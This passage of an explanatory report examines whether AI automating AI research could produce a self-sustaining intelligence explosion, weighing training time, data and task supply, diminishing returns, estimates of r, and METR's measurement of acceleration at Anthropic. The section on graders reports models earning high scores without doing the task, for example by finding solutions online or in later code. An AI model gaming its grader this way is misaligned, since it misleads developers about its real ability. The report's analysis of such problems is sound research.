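If training always took three months, it would firmly limit how often a developer could produce new models. But the limit disappears if runs keep getting shorter. If the first run took three months and each later run took half as long as the one before, any number of runs would take less than six months in total. No real developer could shorten its runs forever, but the example shows how a step that takes up most of the schedule at first can matter very little later.

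Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different model. He defines a number, R, that compares how much a small gain in AI's research ability helps later research with how much harder further progress becomes. Gains grow from one development cycle to the next if R is above 1 and fade if it is below 1. The cycle's length doesn't affect whether R is above 1, so slow training alone can't stop AI self-improvement from sustaining itself.

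It does affect how quickly gains grow. However fast the research, the growth rate of a small gain can't exceed

ln(R) / τ

where τ is the time before an improvement makes research more productive. In other words, the gain can at most multiply by R once per cycle. If R is 2, a six-month cycle allows it to grow fourfold in a year, and a three-month cycle allows sixteenfold. Burtsev uses six months in his main scenarios, but he chose that figure as plausible and didn't measure it.

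Even with a six-month cycle, progress can be very fast if the feedback is strong enough. In Burtsev's most extreme scenario, AI goes from broad human-level competence to superintelligence in 0.45 years, less than one cycle, because improvements from the months before are still taking effect. His settings are illustrative, so this isn't a forecast.

Training time is therefore more likely to lengthen the early phase of a speedup than to limit the speedup itself. Forethought estimates that this phase could take anywhere from 20 per cent longer to more than three times as long, which at the upper end could turn five months into sixteen. Training time would set a lasting limit only if developers couldn't keep shortening their runs and post-training couldn't make up the difference. Outsiders can't currently check either condition, and Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring developers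 to report how much training runs and experiments slow their progress.

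## Could data and feedback from the real world run short?

More chips and shorter training runs wouldn't help a developer that had run out of useful training data. In the interviews described earlier, researchers cited data as a constraint less than half as often as computing power. But developers need several different kinds of data, and they may have plenty of one while another runs short.

Most of a model's knowledge comes from pre-training, where it learns to predict the next piece of text in a vast collection of writing, mostly from the internet. Reinforcement learning needs tasks for the model to attempt, an environment to attempt them in (a simulated website, for example) and a grader, usually a program, that scores each attempt. Developers also need feedback on work that no program can score reliably. IEEE Spectrum describes an early version of this, in which crowd workers graded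 chatbots' answers. Most people can tell whether a chatbot has been helpful, but far fewer can tell whether a merger contract is sound, and nobody can tell whether a new drug works until patients have taken it.

### How long will the text last?

In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated for Epoch AI that people have published about 300 trillion tokens of usable text, with a 90 per cent interval from 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. A token is a fragment of text, on average about 0.8 of an English word. They gave an 80 per cent chance that models would be using the whole stock sometime between 2026 and 2032.

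The date depends on how developers use the text. If they choose the model size that performs best for a given amount of computing power, the stock should last until about 2028. But companies often overtrain, meaning they train smaller models on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. If they overtrain by a factor of five, the stock lasts until 2027, and a factor of 100 would have used it up by 2025.

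In 2022, the same group had predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They moved the date later after other researchers found that carefully filtered web pages work as well as books and papers, and that a model can train on the same text several times. Running out of text wouldn't stop progress immediately. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that developers could train larger models on the same text, which would give gains equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power before levelling off.

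Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), the fullest reply to the data argument, says that a shortage of text would do little to slow automated research. Better software lets models reach the same ability with less data, and researchers can reuse the same text in every experiment. This is right about the quantity of text, but Forethought also thinks a large part of the measured progress in algorithms may really come from better data. If so, forecasts that extend the past trend assume that data will keep getting better, even if developers never need more of it.

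### What developers pay for tasks

For an Epoch AI newsletter in early 2026, Barber and Denain gathered accounts from 18 people at AI developers and at the start-ups that sell them training environments. One such environment is a copy of Airbnb, in which a model might have to find the cheapest two-bedroom listing for certain dates. Most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000 to make, and a convincing copy of a complicated product like Slack can cost around $300,000. Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that a developer spends about $2,400 on computing for each task during training, so a developer that buys a cheap but useless task wastes more on computing than it saves on the price.

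Anthropic had reportedly discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. At the usual prices, that would buy 500,000 to 5 million tasks if none of the money went on the environments themselves. In July 2026, the blogger willdepue estimated in *A Stargate for Data* that developers together spend roughly $7 billion a year with data vendors. He forecast more than $100 billion by 2030, a rough figure that assumes data budgets will follow computing budgets. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic alone spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026. Developers could therefore spend several times as much on data if money were the main obstacle.

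The people who make the tasks say money isn't the main obstacle. One founder told Barber and Denain that finding experts is fairly easy, but managing them and checking their work is hard. In some fields the experts are scarce too. Peter McIntyre runs Trajectory Labs, which builds environments to train models to resist prompt injection (hidden instructions that hijack a model). He told the AI news outlet Transformer that there are only so many first-rate specialists in such attacks, and that "if you try to do it too quickly, you'll just produce slop". These people sell environments, so they have some interest in saying good ones are hard to make.

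Tasks also stop being useful as models improve. A model learns nothing from a task it always fails or always passes. According to Barber and Denain, developers want an initial success rate of at least 2 or 3 per cent, and may discard a task once the rate reaches about 70 per cent. Faster progress would use up tasks faster, so automated researchers would need a growing supply of harder ones.

### Can AI write its own training tasks?

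AI already writes many programming tasks. According to *SWE-TRACE* (2026), public collections of these tasks grew quickly in 2025, from one with 2,438 tasks based on real projects to another with 50,000 that a program had generated from 128 projects. The survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system in which one agent builds the environment, another writes the tests and a third writes the problem description. In a different system, agents break working software to create repair tasks.

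The largest of these experiments with published results, *daVinci-Env* (2026), used a group of agents to build 45,320 environments from about 12,800 software projects, of which about 10,000 environments remained after filtering. Models with 32 billion and 72 billion parameters, trained on examples of work in these environments, solved 62.4 and 66 per cent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. Scores rose with no sign of levelling off as the training set grew, although each doubling of the data added only about as many points as the one before. The models also improved at mathematics and scientific questions.

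These environments still came from software that people had written. *Training Versatile Coding Agents in Synthetic Environments* (2025) reports on agents that trained in synthetic environments instead. They did slightly worse than competing agents on SWE-bench Verified, though with fewer training examples than some of them, and better on the other benchmarks tested. *ReSyn* (2026) extends the idea to reasoning puzzles. A model writes the puzzles and the code that checks the answers, and training on them raised scores on two reasoning benchmarks by 14 and 27 per cent in relative terms. Training with code that checked answers also worked better than training with answers the model had written itself.

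AI can also adjust the difficulty of training tasks. The system in *SETA* (2026) makes each task harder or easier, or moves it to a new setting, depending on how well the model being trained performs on it. This addresses the problem of tasks becoming less useful as the model improves, at least for command-line tasks.

Developers can also distil a large model, which means training a smaller one on its output. This helps smaller models catch up, but the best model has no better one to copy. Developers can still improve it by having it think about a problem for a long time and then training it on the result, as long as there is a way to check whether the extra thinking produced a better answer.

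Graders often fail at this. Barber and Denain found that people in the industry worried most about models that get a high score without doing the task. A model might look up the solution online, or find it in a later version of the code it is supposed to repair. This had become less common over the previous year, but making a grader robust still took many attempts. METR's finding about code that maintainers would reject suggests that even honest work can pass the tests and still be bad. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) adds that reliable tasks often need a lot of checking by hand, which limits how many anyone can make. *daVinci-Env* filtered out more than three quarters of its environments, some because they were trivial and others because the problem description didn't match the code change.

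The experiments are good evidence that AI can supply its own practice material in programming. They don't show that a model can keep improving over many generations on tasks it wrote for itself, which a feedback loop would require.

### What happens when AI has learned what people know?

Today's best data mostly comes from existing human knowledge. For example, developers hire bankers to build financial models step by step, or have AI rebuild complex software that people have already written. Forethought uses the term "human-quality ceiling" for the best data that developers can easily get this way. To go beyond it, AI has to construct better examples than any it has seen, which takes more thought and computing power.

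New techniques cause a related problem. Current models understand the transformer because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If automated researchers invented a replacement, their successors would have only a few papers to learn from, and models need many more examples than people do. Forethought calls this a "paradigm tax" and suggests that AI could address the problem by writing the missing tutorials and examples itself, or by finding methods that learn from less data.

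It predicts that both problems will slow a software intelligence explosion without stopping the acceleration, because they make every step harder by about the same proportion. Suppose three successive improvements would take 12, 8 and 5.3 months with unlimited data. If each takes 1.5 times as long, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, and progress still accelerates. But if that multiplier grows by half at each step, from 1.5 to 2.25 to about 3.4, each improvement takes about 18 months and progress does not accelerate.

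Forethought gives reasons to expect a constant handicap, but no measurements. The assumption is fairly plausible in AI research, because a developer can train a model with a new method and see whether it works, even if little has been written about the method. Forethought would be surprised if data problems made the explosion take more than twice as long, but it is less confident about the period before the explosion. There is much less data on research taste than on programming, so developers may need to record researchers at work or build training environments for most parts of the job before AI can take it over.

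### Work that nobody can check automatically

Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (July 2026) sets out the sceptics' case. AI can generate and check its own practice problems in mathematics, as Naam also points out. It can produce ten thousand business plans just as easily, but it has no comparable way to find out which would make money. Self-driving cars show how slow learning from the real world can be. They practised partly in simulation, much as chess programs did, but took decades instead of hours because safety limited how quickly each version could learn on real roads.

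Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy group GovAI, thinks this problem affects AI research too. He told the publication Transformer that running a huge computing cluster or coordinating dozens of research projects takes practical knowledge that nobody has written down. Even if every employee at the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and explained their work aloud, he would expect months of recording, a failed first attempt and more time to learn how to use the recordings. He thinks such delays could add several years.

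Reed (2026) makes a stronger claim about other fields in *The Goodhart Singularity*, arguing that AI will get good at most work only by doing it in the real economy. For most jobs, the internet contains descriptions and advice but no record of the steps people took, so training on it is like teaching a program chess from commentary without any games. Programming is an exception because the text is the work itself. Learning more from each example doesn't help when there are no examples, and Reed doubts that simulation can supply them. For instance, nobody knows what customers will pay for a new product until someone offers it to them, so a simulation would have to rely on guesses.

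Forethought replies that automated researchers would first invent a way of learning that needs no more data than a person does. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning method produced expert players of both games, and the transformer, designed for text, also works for images and sound. With such a method, a thousand people in each occupation could provide about 300 years of experience by recording their screens and surroundings for four months. Forethought guesses that AI would learn to do most work in competitive industries within a year of a software intelligence explosion.

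AlphaZero is weak evidence that a general way of learning is possible, because chess and Go have exact rules and a perfect automatic scorer. The human brain is better evidence, since evolution never selected people for their ability to do physics or accounting, though people also learn from teachers and from the consequences of their mistakes. Recordings of workers would show what they did, but not always whether it was the right thing to do. They could probably bring AI up to ordinary competence faster than they could take it beyond the best people.

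Companies would also have to hand over the recordings. As Forethought acknowledges, many companies treat their data as their main advantage, and AI developers currently win them as customers by promising never to train on it. Forethought thinks a developer could offer each company a private version of the model trained on that company's data. That seems workable, but it would be slower than pooling data from a whole industry.

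### Fast research, slower spread

Reed's argument is much stronger for running a company than for improving AI. A developer can measure whether new code runs faster or a new training method lowers a model's error, so AI research might accelerate a great deal while other abilities improve at about the old pace. Cunningham and colleagues model this possibility by separating narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which matter to the economy. In their model, only the narrow ones affect whether progress in algorithms sustains itself. They expect the real division to be less clean, with progress speeding up on most work that is easy to check, including much of mathematics and programming, and some of that progress spilling over into other fields.

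Some AI research also takes a lot of resources to check. Researchers can tell quickly and clearly whether a change makes a model cheaper to run, but they may need a large training run to judge a new network design. Cunningham and colleagues show how this difference could produce a "growth spurt" that fades. By Amdahl's law, if training involves two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute and AI improves only one of them, overall efficiency can at most double. Rapid gains on the easily checked parts of AI research are therefore weak evidence that the whole will keep accelerating.

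Progress could be gradual in one field and very fast in another. If AI improved at five times the old pace on work that is easy to check and at the old pace elsewhere, two years would bring ten years' worth of progress in programming but only two years' worth in management. Someone who judged AI by its effect on ordinary offices would think little had changed. Hacking would probably be among the fast fields, because it is easy to check whether a break-in worked, so slow progress in offices would be weak evidence of how dangerous the models had become.

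The slower fields might not stay slow. If Reed is right, they would improve as companies put AI to work and share the results, which would take years and happen largely in public. If Forethought is right, they could lag until automated researchers found a better way of learning, then catch up within about a year. Researchers could gauge which is more likely by testing whether training on checkable tasks makes models better at work that can be judged only by experts or through experience. *daVinci-Env* reports gains in mathematics and science, but these don't answer the question because a program can check the answers on those benchmarks.

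## Do diminishing returns stop the feedback loop?

The last of the five bottlenecks is diminishing returns, a term people use for two different claims. The first is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so later ones take more effort no matter who is looking. The second is that, past some point, extra intelligence might add so little that AI far smarter than people would be only slightly better at research. This second claim bears on Amodei's question about how much being smarter helps.

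Economists have good evidence that ideas get harder to find. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, found that fields from farming to computer chips needed more and more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate. The same is probably true of AI, but the feedback loop won't necessarily fade, because better AI also supplies more research effort.

### When does each doubling come faster than the last?

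Forethought uses a toy model to show when diminishing returns stop the feedback loop. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of the software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. Suppose the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18. Two researchers need three months for the first of these, and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the number of papers needed keeps growing by half each time, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.1 months and so on. In the model, an unlimited number of doublings then fit into eight months.

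Ideas get harder to find whether the feedback loop speeds up or slows down. Which one happens depends on whether the work needed for each doubling grows by more or less than the workforce does.

The returns to research effort, r, express this as a single number: how many times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort so far. "Doubling" here includes any improvement that helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. If S is the quality of the software and E is cumulative effort, then S grows in proportion to E^r. Doubling S requires multiplying E by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. The workforce has doubled in the meantime, which gives

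time for the next doubling ÷ time for the last one = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a month.

| r | Work per doubling, compared with the last | Time per doubling, compared with the last | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2.38 times | 1.19 times | About 7 doublings in the first year, then fewer |
| 1 | 2 times | The same | 12 doublings every year |
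| 1.2 | 1.78 times | 0.89 times | Unlimited improvement after about 9 months |
| 3 | 1.26 times | 0.63 times | Unlimited improvement in under 3 months |

Nobody expects unlimited improvement in reality. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) shows that the formula reaches infinity only because it treats improvement as continuous. A real loop runs in steps, and it can complete infinitely many in a limited time only if they shorten quickly enough. Halving each step is enough, as in the earlier example of ever-shorter training runs, but steps of 1 month, 1/2 a month, 1/3 of a month, 1/4 of a month and so on add up to an unlimited time. A minimum step time, such as a week, rules out infinite improvement in a limited time, but growth can still be faster than exponential, so the minimum doesn't make progress gradual.

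A shortage of experiment compute lowers r. Davidson and Houlden break r into three parts:

r = λ × α / β

Here λ is the parallelisation penalty, α is the weight of cognitive labour in research as opposed to experiment compute, and β is how quickly ideas get harder to find. Their middle values are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.25, which give r = 1.2. If α were 0.4 instead, r would be 0.96 and the loop would fade.

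They also assume that the weight stays the same however much labour AI supplies. In the constant-elasticity model, the weight shrinks as labour grows if labour is a poor substitute for chips. With ρ at −0.2, multiplying labour by ten cuts the weight from 0.5 to 0.39 and r from 1.2 to 0.93, and multiplying it by a thousand cuts r to 0.48. A loop could therefore start out self-sustaining but stall after three or four doublings, unless better software also reduced the compute that experiments need.

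### How large is r?

Forethought estimates r by comparing how quickly software improved with how quickly the number of human researchers grew. It relies mostly on work by Epoch AI, whose central estimate for computer vision is 1.4, with a 90 per cent range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch AI's estimates for other kinds of software are more scattered:

- 0.8 for chess programs
- 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method of solving planning problems
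- 1.6 for how little data reinforcement learning needs
- 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems

Forethought then adjusts these figures by judgement. It raises them to about 1 to 4 because they leave out most new abilities and improvements made after the main training run, then lowers the range to 0.5 to 2 for a world in which hardware stops growing. At 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and at 2 it takes 0.71 times as long, so the range includes both progress that soon slows and an explosion.

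Five months later, Davidson and Houlden went through the adjustments one at a time, starting from the computer vision figure.

| Adjustment | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision, from past data | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also makes each AI researcher more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer pick the easy discoveries at each new scale of hardware | 1.7 |
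| Some of the best improvements are already gone by 2030 | 1.2 |

The step in the fifth row is based on some data, while most of the others are closer to guesses. Epoch AI found that training efficiency in computer vision doubled every nine months, but OpenAI, which measured progress at a fixed level of ability, found that it doubled every 16 months. Davidson and Houlden multiply by 9/16 to account for the difference.

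Several of these adjustments change r by far more than the gap between the final estimate of 1.2 and the threshold of 1, so the estimate is weak evidence that the loop would sustain itself. Davidson and Houlden treat it as weak evidence too, and use a range from 0.4 to 3.6, which implies a chance of about 60 per cent that progress would accelerate after AI took over the research.

### How far and how fast would a loop run?

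Even with r above 1, the loop would eventually stop, because there is a limit to how efficient software can become. Davidson and Houlden guess how far away that limit is by comparing AI training with human learning. They suppose that the first AI able to do all AI research takes about 10^28 calculations to train, while 30 years of human learning takes the equivalent of about 10^24. Training could then become roughly 10,000 times more efficient before it matched human learning, with a plausible range from 100 times to a million.

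Human learning probably isn't the limit either. A brain sees little data for its size, much of what a researcher learns has nothing to do with AI, and evolution was limited to slow nerve cells. Davidson and Houlden estimate that there is room for a further improvement by a factor of 10^4 to 10^10. The total improvement, a factor of 10^6 to 10^16, equals 6 to 16 years of AI progress at the recent rate. They say this estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork.

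They simulated many combinations of these assumptions, with hardware held fixed and software progress starting between 2 and 32 times faster than before. In addition to the one-year estimates given in section five, they estimate a chance of about 40 per cent of fitting three years of progress into four months, and about 10 per cent of fitting ten years into the same period. They don't expect progress to average 30 times its old pace over a year without a major new approach to AI.

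These results depend only partly on r being above 1. With every parameter at its middle value, the equations give about 26 software doublings in the first year, or a little over three years' worth of AI progress. But the pace never rises more than about 17 per cent above its starting level, and it begins to fall after about eight doublings as the easy improvements run out. If r starts at 0.8 instead of 1.2, the first year still brings nearly two years' worth of progress.

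Most of the gain in these middle cases comes from the jump when AI takes over the research, which immediately makes software progress eight times faster. The loop mainly determines how long that pace lasts. One reason is that extra labour speeds up progress much less in Davidson and Houlden's model than in the simple formula above. Doubling the number of AI researchers raises the pace by only about 23 per cent, because of the parallelisation penalty and the need for experiments. With r at 1.2, software would have to double 20 times before the pace doubled, compared with six times in the simple formula. Compressing ten years into one requires a high r together with distant limits or a very large initial jump.

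The simulation starts when AI can already do all the research, so it may overstate the jump. Less capable systems would have sped up research before then and used up some of the easier improvements. Davidson and Houlden tested a version in which the speedup builds gradually and found that their main conclusions held.

### Is today's loop strong enough?

Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. The general condition that Cunningham and colleagues derive, which came up in the section on experiment compute, also works while people still do much of it. In their baseline model, the condition is

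s + a × c > 1

Suppose algorithms get 1 per cent better. This directly changes the rate of new improvements by *s* per cent, where *s* is well below 1 in older industries because ideas get harder to find. It also raises capability by *c* per cent, and each extra per cent of capability raises the rate of improvement by *a* per cent.

To put numbers on this, Cunningham and colleagues combine people, AI and experiments into a single quantity of research effort. The condition becomes

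return to research × effort gained from capability × capability gained from algorithms > 1

The return to research is r with experiment compute counted as part of effort. Cunningham and colleagues set this return to 1, because the efficiency of training algorithms has roughly tripled each year, and so have staff and experiment compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Doubling training efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself if a gain of 4.5 points doubles research effort, or about 15 per cent more effort per point.

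Cunningham and colleagues compare this threshold with a rough estimate for recent models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped engineers at all. If AI has since made researchers four times as productive, as Anthropic's staff estimated, effort has doubled every eight points, a gain of about 9 per cent per point. This is below the threshold, even with a fourfold figure that they think is very likely too high.

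Lower estimates of productivity leave a much larger gap. The table applies the same calculation to Kwa's and Redwood Research's estimates from the section on partial automation. The last column uses Redwood's guess that research progress grows as labour to the power 0.55.

| Gain in researchers' productivity | Points needed to double effort (threshold: 4.5) | How many times stronger the loop would have to be | The same, allowing for experiments |
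|---|---|---|---|
| 4 times (Anthropic's staff) | 8 | 1.8 | 3.2 |
| 2.5 times (Kwa) | 12 | 2.7 | 4.9 |
| 1.55 times (Redwood) | 25 | 5.6 | 10 |

Naam's claim that the loop would have to be five to ten times stronger matches the bottom row, so a gap that large is reasonable if AI has helped researchers as little as Redwood guessed. But the size of the gap depends heavily on how much AI has helped and on how much of research is thinking, so it is not a stable property of AI research.

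The average over 16 points also doesn't show whether the loop is getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues think it is, noting that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight points, effort would have doubled every four points over that period, which is just enough for the loop to sustain itself. With Redwood's figure, the loop would still be too weak by a factor of nearly three.

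The return to research is just as uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate, covering every kind of software improvement, that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. That would raise the return to about 2.1, and then even the average gain of 9 per cent per point would be enough. But Gundlach and colleagues found that training small models became only about 1.5 times as efficient each year, which would lower the return to about 0.4. The return would also be lower if research effort has grown more than threefold a year, which is likely now that companies run so many coding agents.

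In a METR note, two of the paper's co-authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They consider the most uncertain part of the model to be the effect of better AI systems on the rate of algorithmic progress. Plausible inputs put the loop on either side of the threshold, so the calculation is useful mainly for showing which measurements matter.

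Progress could also sustain itself through revenue, which this calculation leaves out. More capable AI earns more money, which pays for more chips and data, which make AI more capable again. Cunningham and colleagues add this economic loop in a later version of their model, where it can make progress self-sustaining even if the software loop is too weak to do so alone. The economic loop is slower than the software loop because it requires building chips and data centres.

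Developers also learn from each other. Burtsev shows that the industry can sustain a feedback loop even if no single company can. Suppose each gain at one of two companies leads to further gains 0.7 times as large there and 0.4 times as large at the other. Each company's gains would shrink every cycle if it worked alone, but with both learning from each other, their combined gains would grow by 10% per cycle. An estimate based on one company may therefore understate the loop's strength.

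### How much does a more capable researcher add?

All of this assumes that AI continues to become more useful for research as it improves. In an undated blog post from Princeton University's centre for information technology policy (CITP), the author argues that it might not, comparing machine design to chess, where extra computing power brings smaller and smaller improvements. If intelligence grew at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, then after time T it would have grown roughly as T × log(T), barely faster than a straight line. The author finds such returns "very plausible" for machine design but accepts that nobody can know for sure.

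The comparison with chess is weaker than it looks, because the size of an improvement depends on the scale. Chess players usually measure strength in Elo points, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that this scale is logarithmic in the odds of winning. Every 400 points multiplies the odds by ten, so steady progress in Elo is exponential progress in the odds of beating a given opponent. Neither scale is obviously the right one for intelligence, but for AI research the useful scale is how much more research gets done.

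A few estimates use a similar scale. Davidson and Houlden asked how much the number of copies of an AI researcher would have to grow to be worth as much as doubling the effective compute used to train it. Small machine learning experiments suggest a little over twice as many copies, and studies of human productivity suggest about four times as many. Cunningham and colleagues use figures from a 2023 Epoch AI study of the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer. Those figures imply a similar range, about two to four times as many copies.

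If these estimates are right, extra capability is worth at least as much as extra copies, and r depends heavily on how much more it is worth. Davidson and Houlden's chain of adjustments would give an r of almost exactly 1 using the figure from machine learning experiments, and 1.5 using the figure from human productivity. If greater capability added nothing beyond a proportionate increase in copies, r would be about 0.6 without that adjustment, and the loop would fade. The two kinds of diminishing returns are therefore connected, because ideas are hard enough to find that the loop probably needs better researchers as well as more of them.

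Cunningham and colleagues' condition gives a similar result for full automation. If AI did all the thinking, thinking carried half the weight in research, and the return to research were 1, the loop would be between half as strong as it needs to be and just strong enough. This leaves out any savings from models becoming cheaper to run, which would make the loop somewhat stronger.

Evidence about human researchers also suggests that ability matters a lot. In the small survey from the section on experiment compute, researchers guessed that progress would be six times as fast if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher. *AI 2027* estimates that AI as good as the best human programmers would speed up algorithmic progress about fivefold, and that AI better than the best human researchers would speed it up 417-fold. The survey answers and these estimates are both opinions, and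 *AI 2027* was written by people who already expected an explosion.

None of these sources measures what happens far beyond the human range, where extra intelligence might start to add less. The Epoch AI study is old and covers benchmark tasks, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that their figure combines studies of different tasks and generations of models. A laboratory could get better evidence by giving several generations of models the same research problems and budget, then measuring how many copies of an older model match one copy of a newer one.

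### Can past human research predict automated research?

The weakest part of the case for a self-sustaining loop is its estimate of r, which relies on a small amount of data about human researchers. The best estimate covers only computer vision over about ten years. Epoch AI measured effort by the number of researchers, which misses changes in their average ability and counts many people who weren't working on the best systems. The estimate also describes the compute needed to train a system, while the feedback loop depends on how many AI researchers a company can run and how good they are.

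Conditions under automated research would also differ from those in the period the data cover. The number of researchers grew over years, whereas automation could multiply the available labour by hundreds within months. Computing power grew throughout the period too. Forethought made downward adjustments to try to correct for this, as did Davidson and Houlden, but nobody has observed software progress at a leading laboratory whose hardware stayed the same.

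Cunningham and colleagues show how badly this could mislead a forecast. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms help only if there is enough training compute to use them, so capability on fixed hardware eventually levels off however productive the researchers are. But they also give a more hopeful interpretation of the finding that past discoveries worked best at large scale. Companies kept buying more chips, so researchers had good reason to look for algorithms that suited larger training runs. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would instead look for algorithms that work well without more compute, and might find them.

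The shape of the formula has some support. The costs of products such as solar panels and transistors have fallen by a steady percentage with each doubling of cumulative production, sometimes for decades. Forethought takes this as indirect evidence that each doubling of research effort brings a fixed number of software doublings, though it acknowledges that production and research differ. Even if the shape is right, r could change when the kind of research changes.

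The speed of AI progress wouldn't settle the question either. In Burtsev's model, more money and chips can speed up progress without strengthening the loop, and a self-sustaining loop can begin too slowly for anyone to notice. To find out whether the loop is self-sustaining, a developer would have to measure, over several generations of models, how much each one helped build the next and how much more work the same improvement took each time.

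## What do measurements inside laboratories show so far?

In August 2026, Anthropic began giving METR some of the data needed for such a measurement. METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks, until 29 October, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) a week later. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had before October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the speedup.

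METR's list of what it saw, which the blogger thezvi reproduces in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes test scores for unreleased models, records of how efficiently models learned at each stage of training, the computing power used for training, staff numbers, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. METR also held about 15 interviews on a wide range of agreed topics, which excluded the most sensitive ones. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the team amounted to about two and a half full-time people. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models.

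METR calls this access unprecedented, but *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) points out that METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models. METR reached its own conclusions, but its evidence was not fully independent of Anthropic, which refused a small number of data requests and had two of its own researchers spend a lot of time collecting and analysing data for METR.

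### How fast are Anthropic's models improving?

METR used Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure progress and found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). NewsBreak's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* quotes METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have made as much benchmark progress in the past year as it did between October 2023 and October 2025.

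On Epoch AI's index, each doubling of training efficiency adds about 4.5 points, so a developer whose scores rise twice as fast is improving as if its effective computing power doubled twice as often. If Anthropic's version works the same way, the figure of 1.9 measures the speed of progress in capabilities, not just how much faster employees work.

The confidence interval covers the noise in one analysis of the data. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Drawing also on evidence that Anthropic kept private, METR judges overall that the pace has roughly doubled, though it wouldn't be surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. METR's staff didn't all agree, but most of those who worked on the project accept the doubling. *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German translation of part of METR's report, gives METR's reason for finding a marked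 acceleration surprising, which is that diminishing returns and the dependence on ever larger training runs should have made one hard to achieve without a remarkable increase in something else.

The estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other developers. METR offers two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated how good its models were, in which case some of the apparent acceleration isn't real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

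METR also warns that the index covers tasks that a program or a language model can grade. Progress on "messy" work, where success is harder to define, may not have sped up as much. But METR also has evidence that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and that the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. The index could therefore overstate or understate progress.

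The figures, which range from 1.3 to 3, all fall within what the opening section called gradual. People who expected a moderate speedup have so far been roughly right about its size, though a runaway speedup could begin the same way.

### How much of the speedup comes from AI?

A research speedup compares the present pace with what it would be now without help from AI. A comparison with Anthropic's own past doesn't quite measure this, because without AI, Anthropic might still have sped up by hiring more people or finding a good new technique, or it might have slowed down as ideas got harder to find.

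METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration and calls this figure very uncertain. If we apply it to the rise from 1 to 1.9, the part due to AI is

research speedup = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) ≈ 1.7

The 80 per cent figure is for October 2026, not the whole year. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's contribution has grown since.

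Earlier in the year, a faster increase in training compute was a serious candidate for the cause. When Mythos Preview seemed to improve on its predecessors unusually quickly, Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, considered whether AI might already have made Anthropic's progress three times as fast. He thought it more likely that Mythos was a single unusual result, or that Anthropic had built a much bigger model. Mythos cost about five times as much to use as its predecessor, which suggested it was about five times the size. If so, progress would soon have returned to its old pace, because a developer can't keep making jumps that large.

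METR's data count against both of these explanations. METR is confident that training compute didn't start to grow faster, and later models continued the trend. Compute is still growing and can still contribute to progress, but METR found that its growth hadn't sped up enough to explain the change. This finding covers only training compute, so a faster increase in experiment compute could still have contributed to the change.

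New techniques are another possible cause. Epoch AI found a clear acceleration in several measures of AI capability that seemed to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. AI gave researchers little help at that time, so one good idea can evidently change the pace of progress a lot. Epoch AI also warns, as METR does, that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

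A similar idea may be implicit in Anthropic's recent results, and METR may have seen evidence it can't publish, either for or against this idea. Interviews and surveys are consistent with AI having doubled the pace of research, but they can't rule out other causes.

### What outsiders can check

METR gave Anthropic a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could publish its conclusions, say that Anthropic had made cuts, and describe in general terms which evidence was missing.

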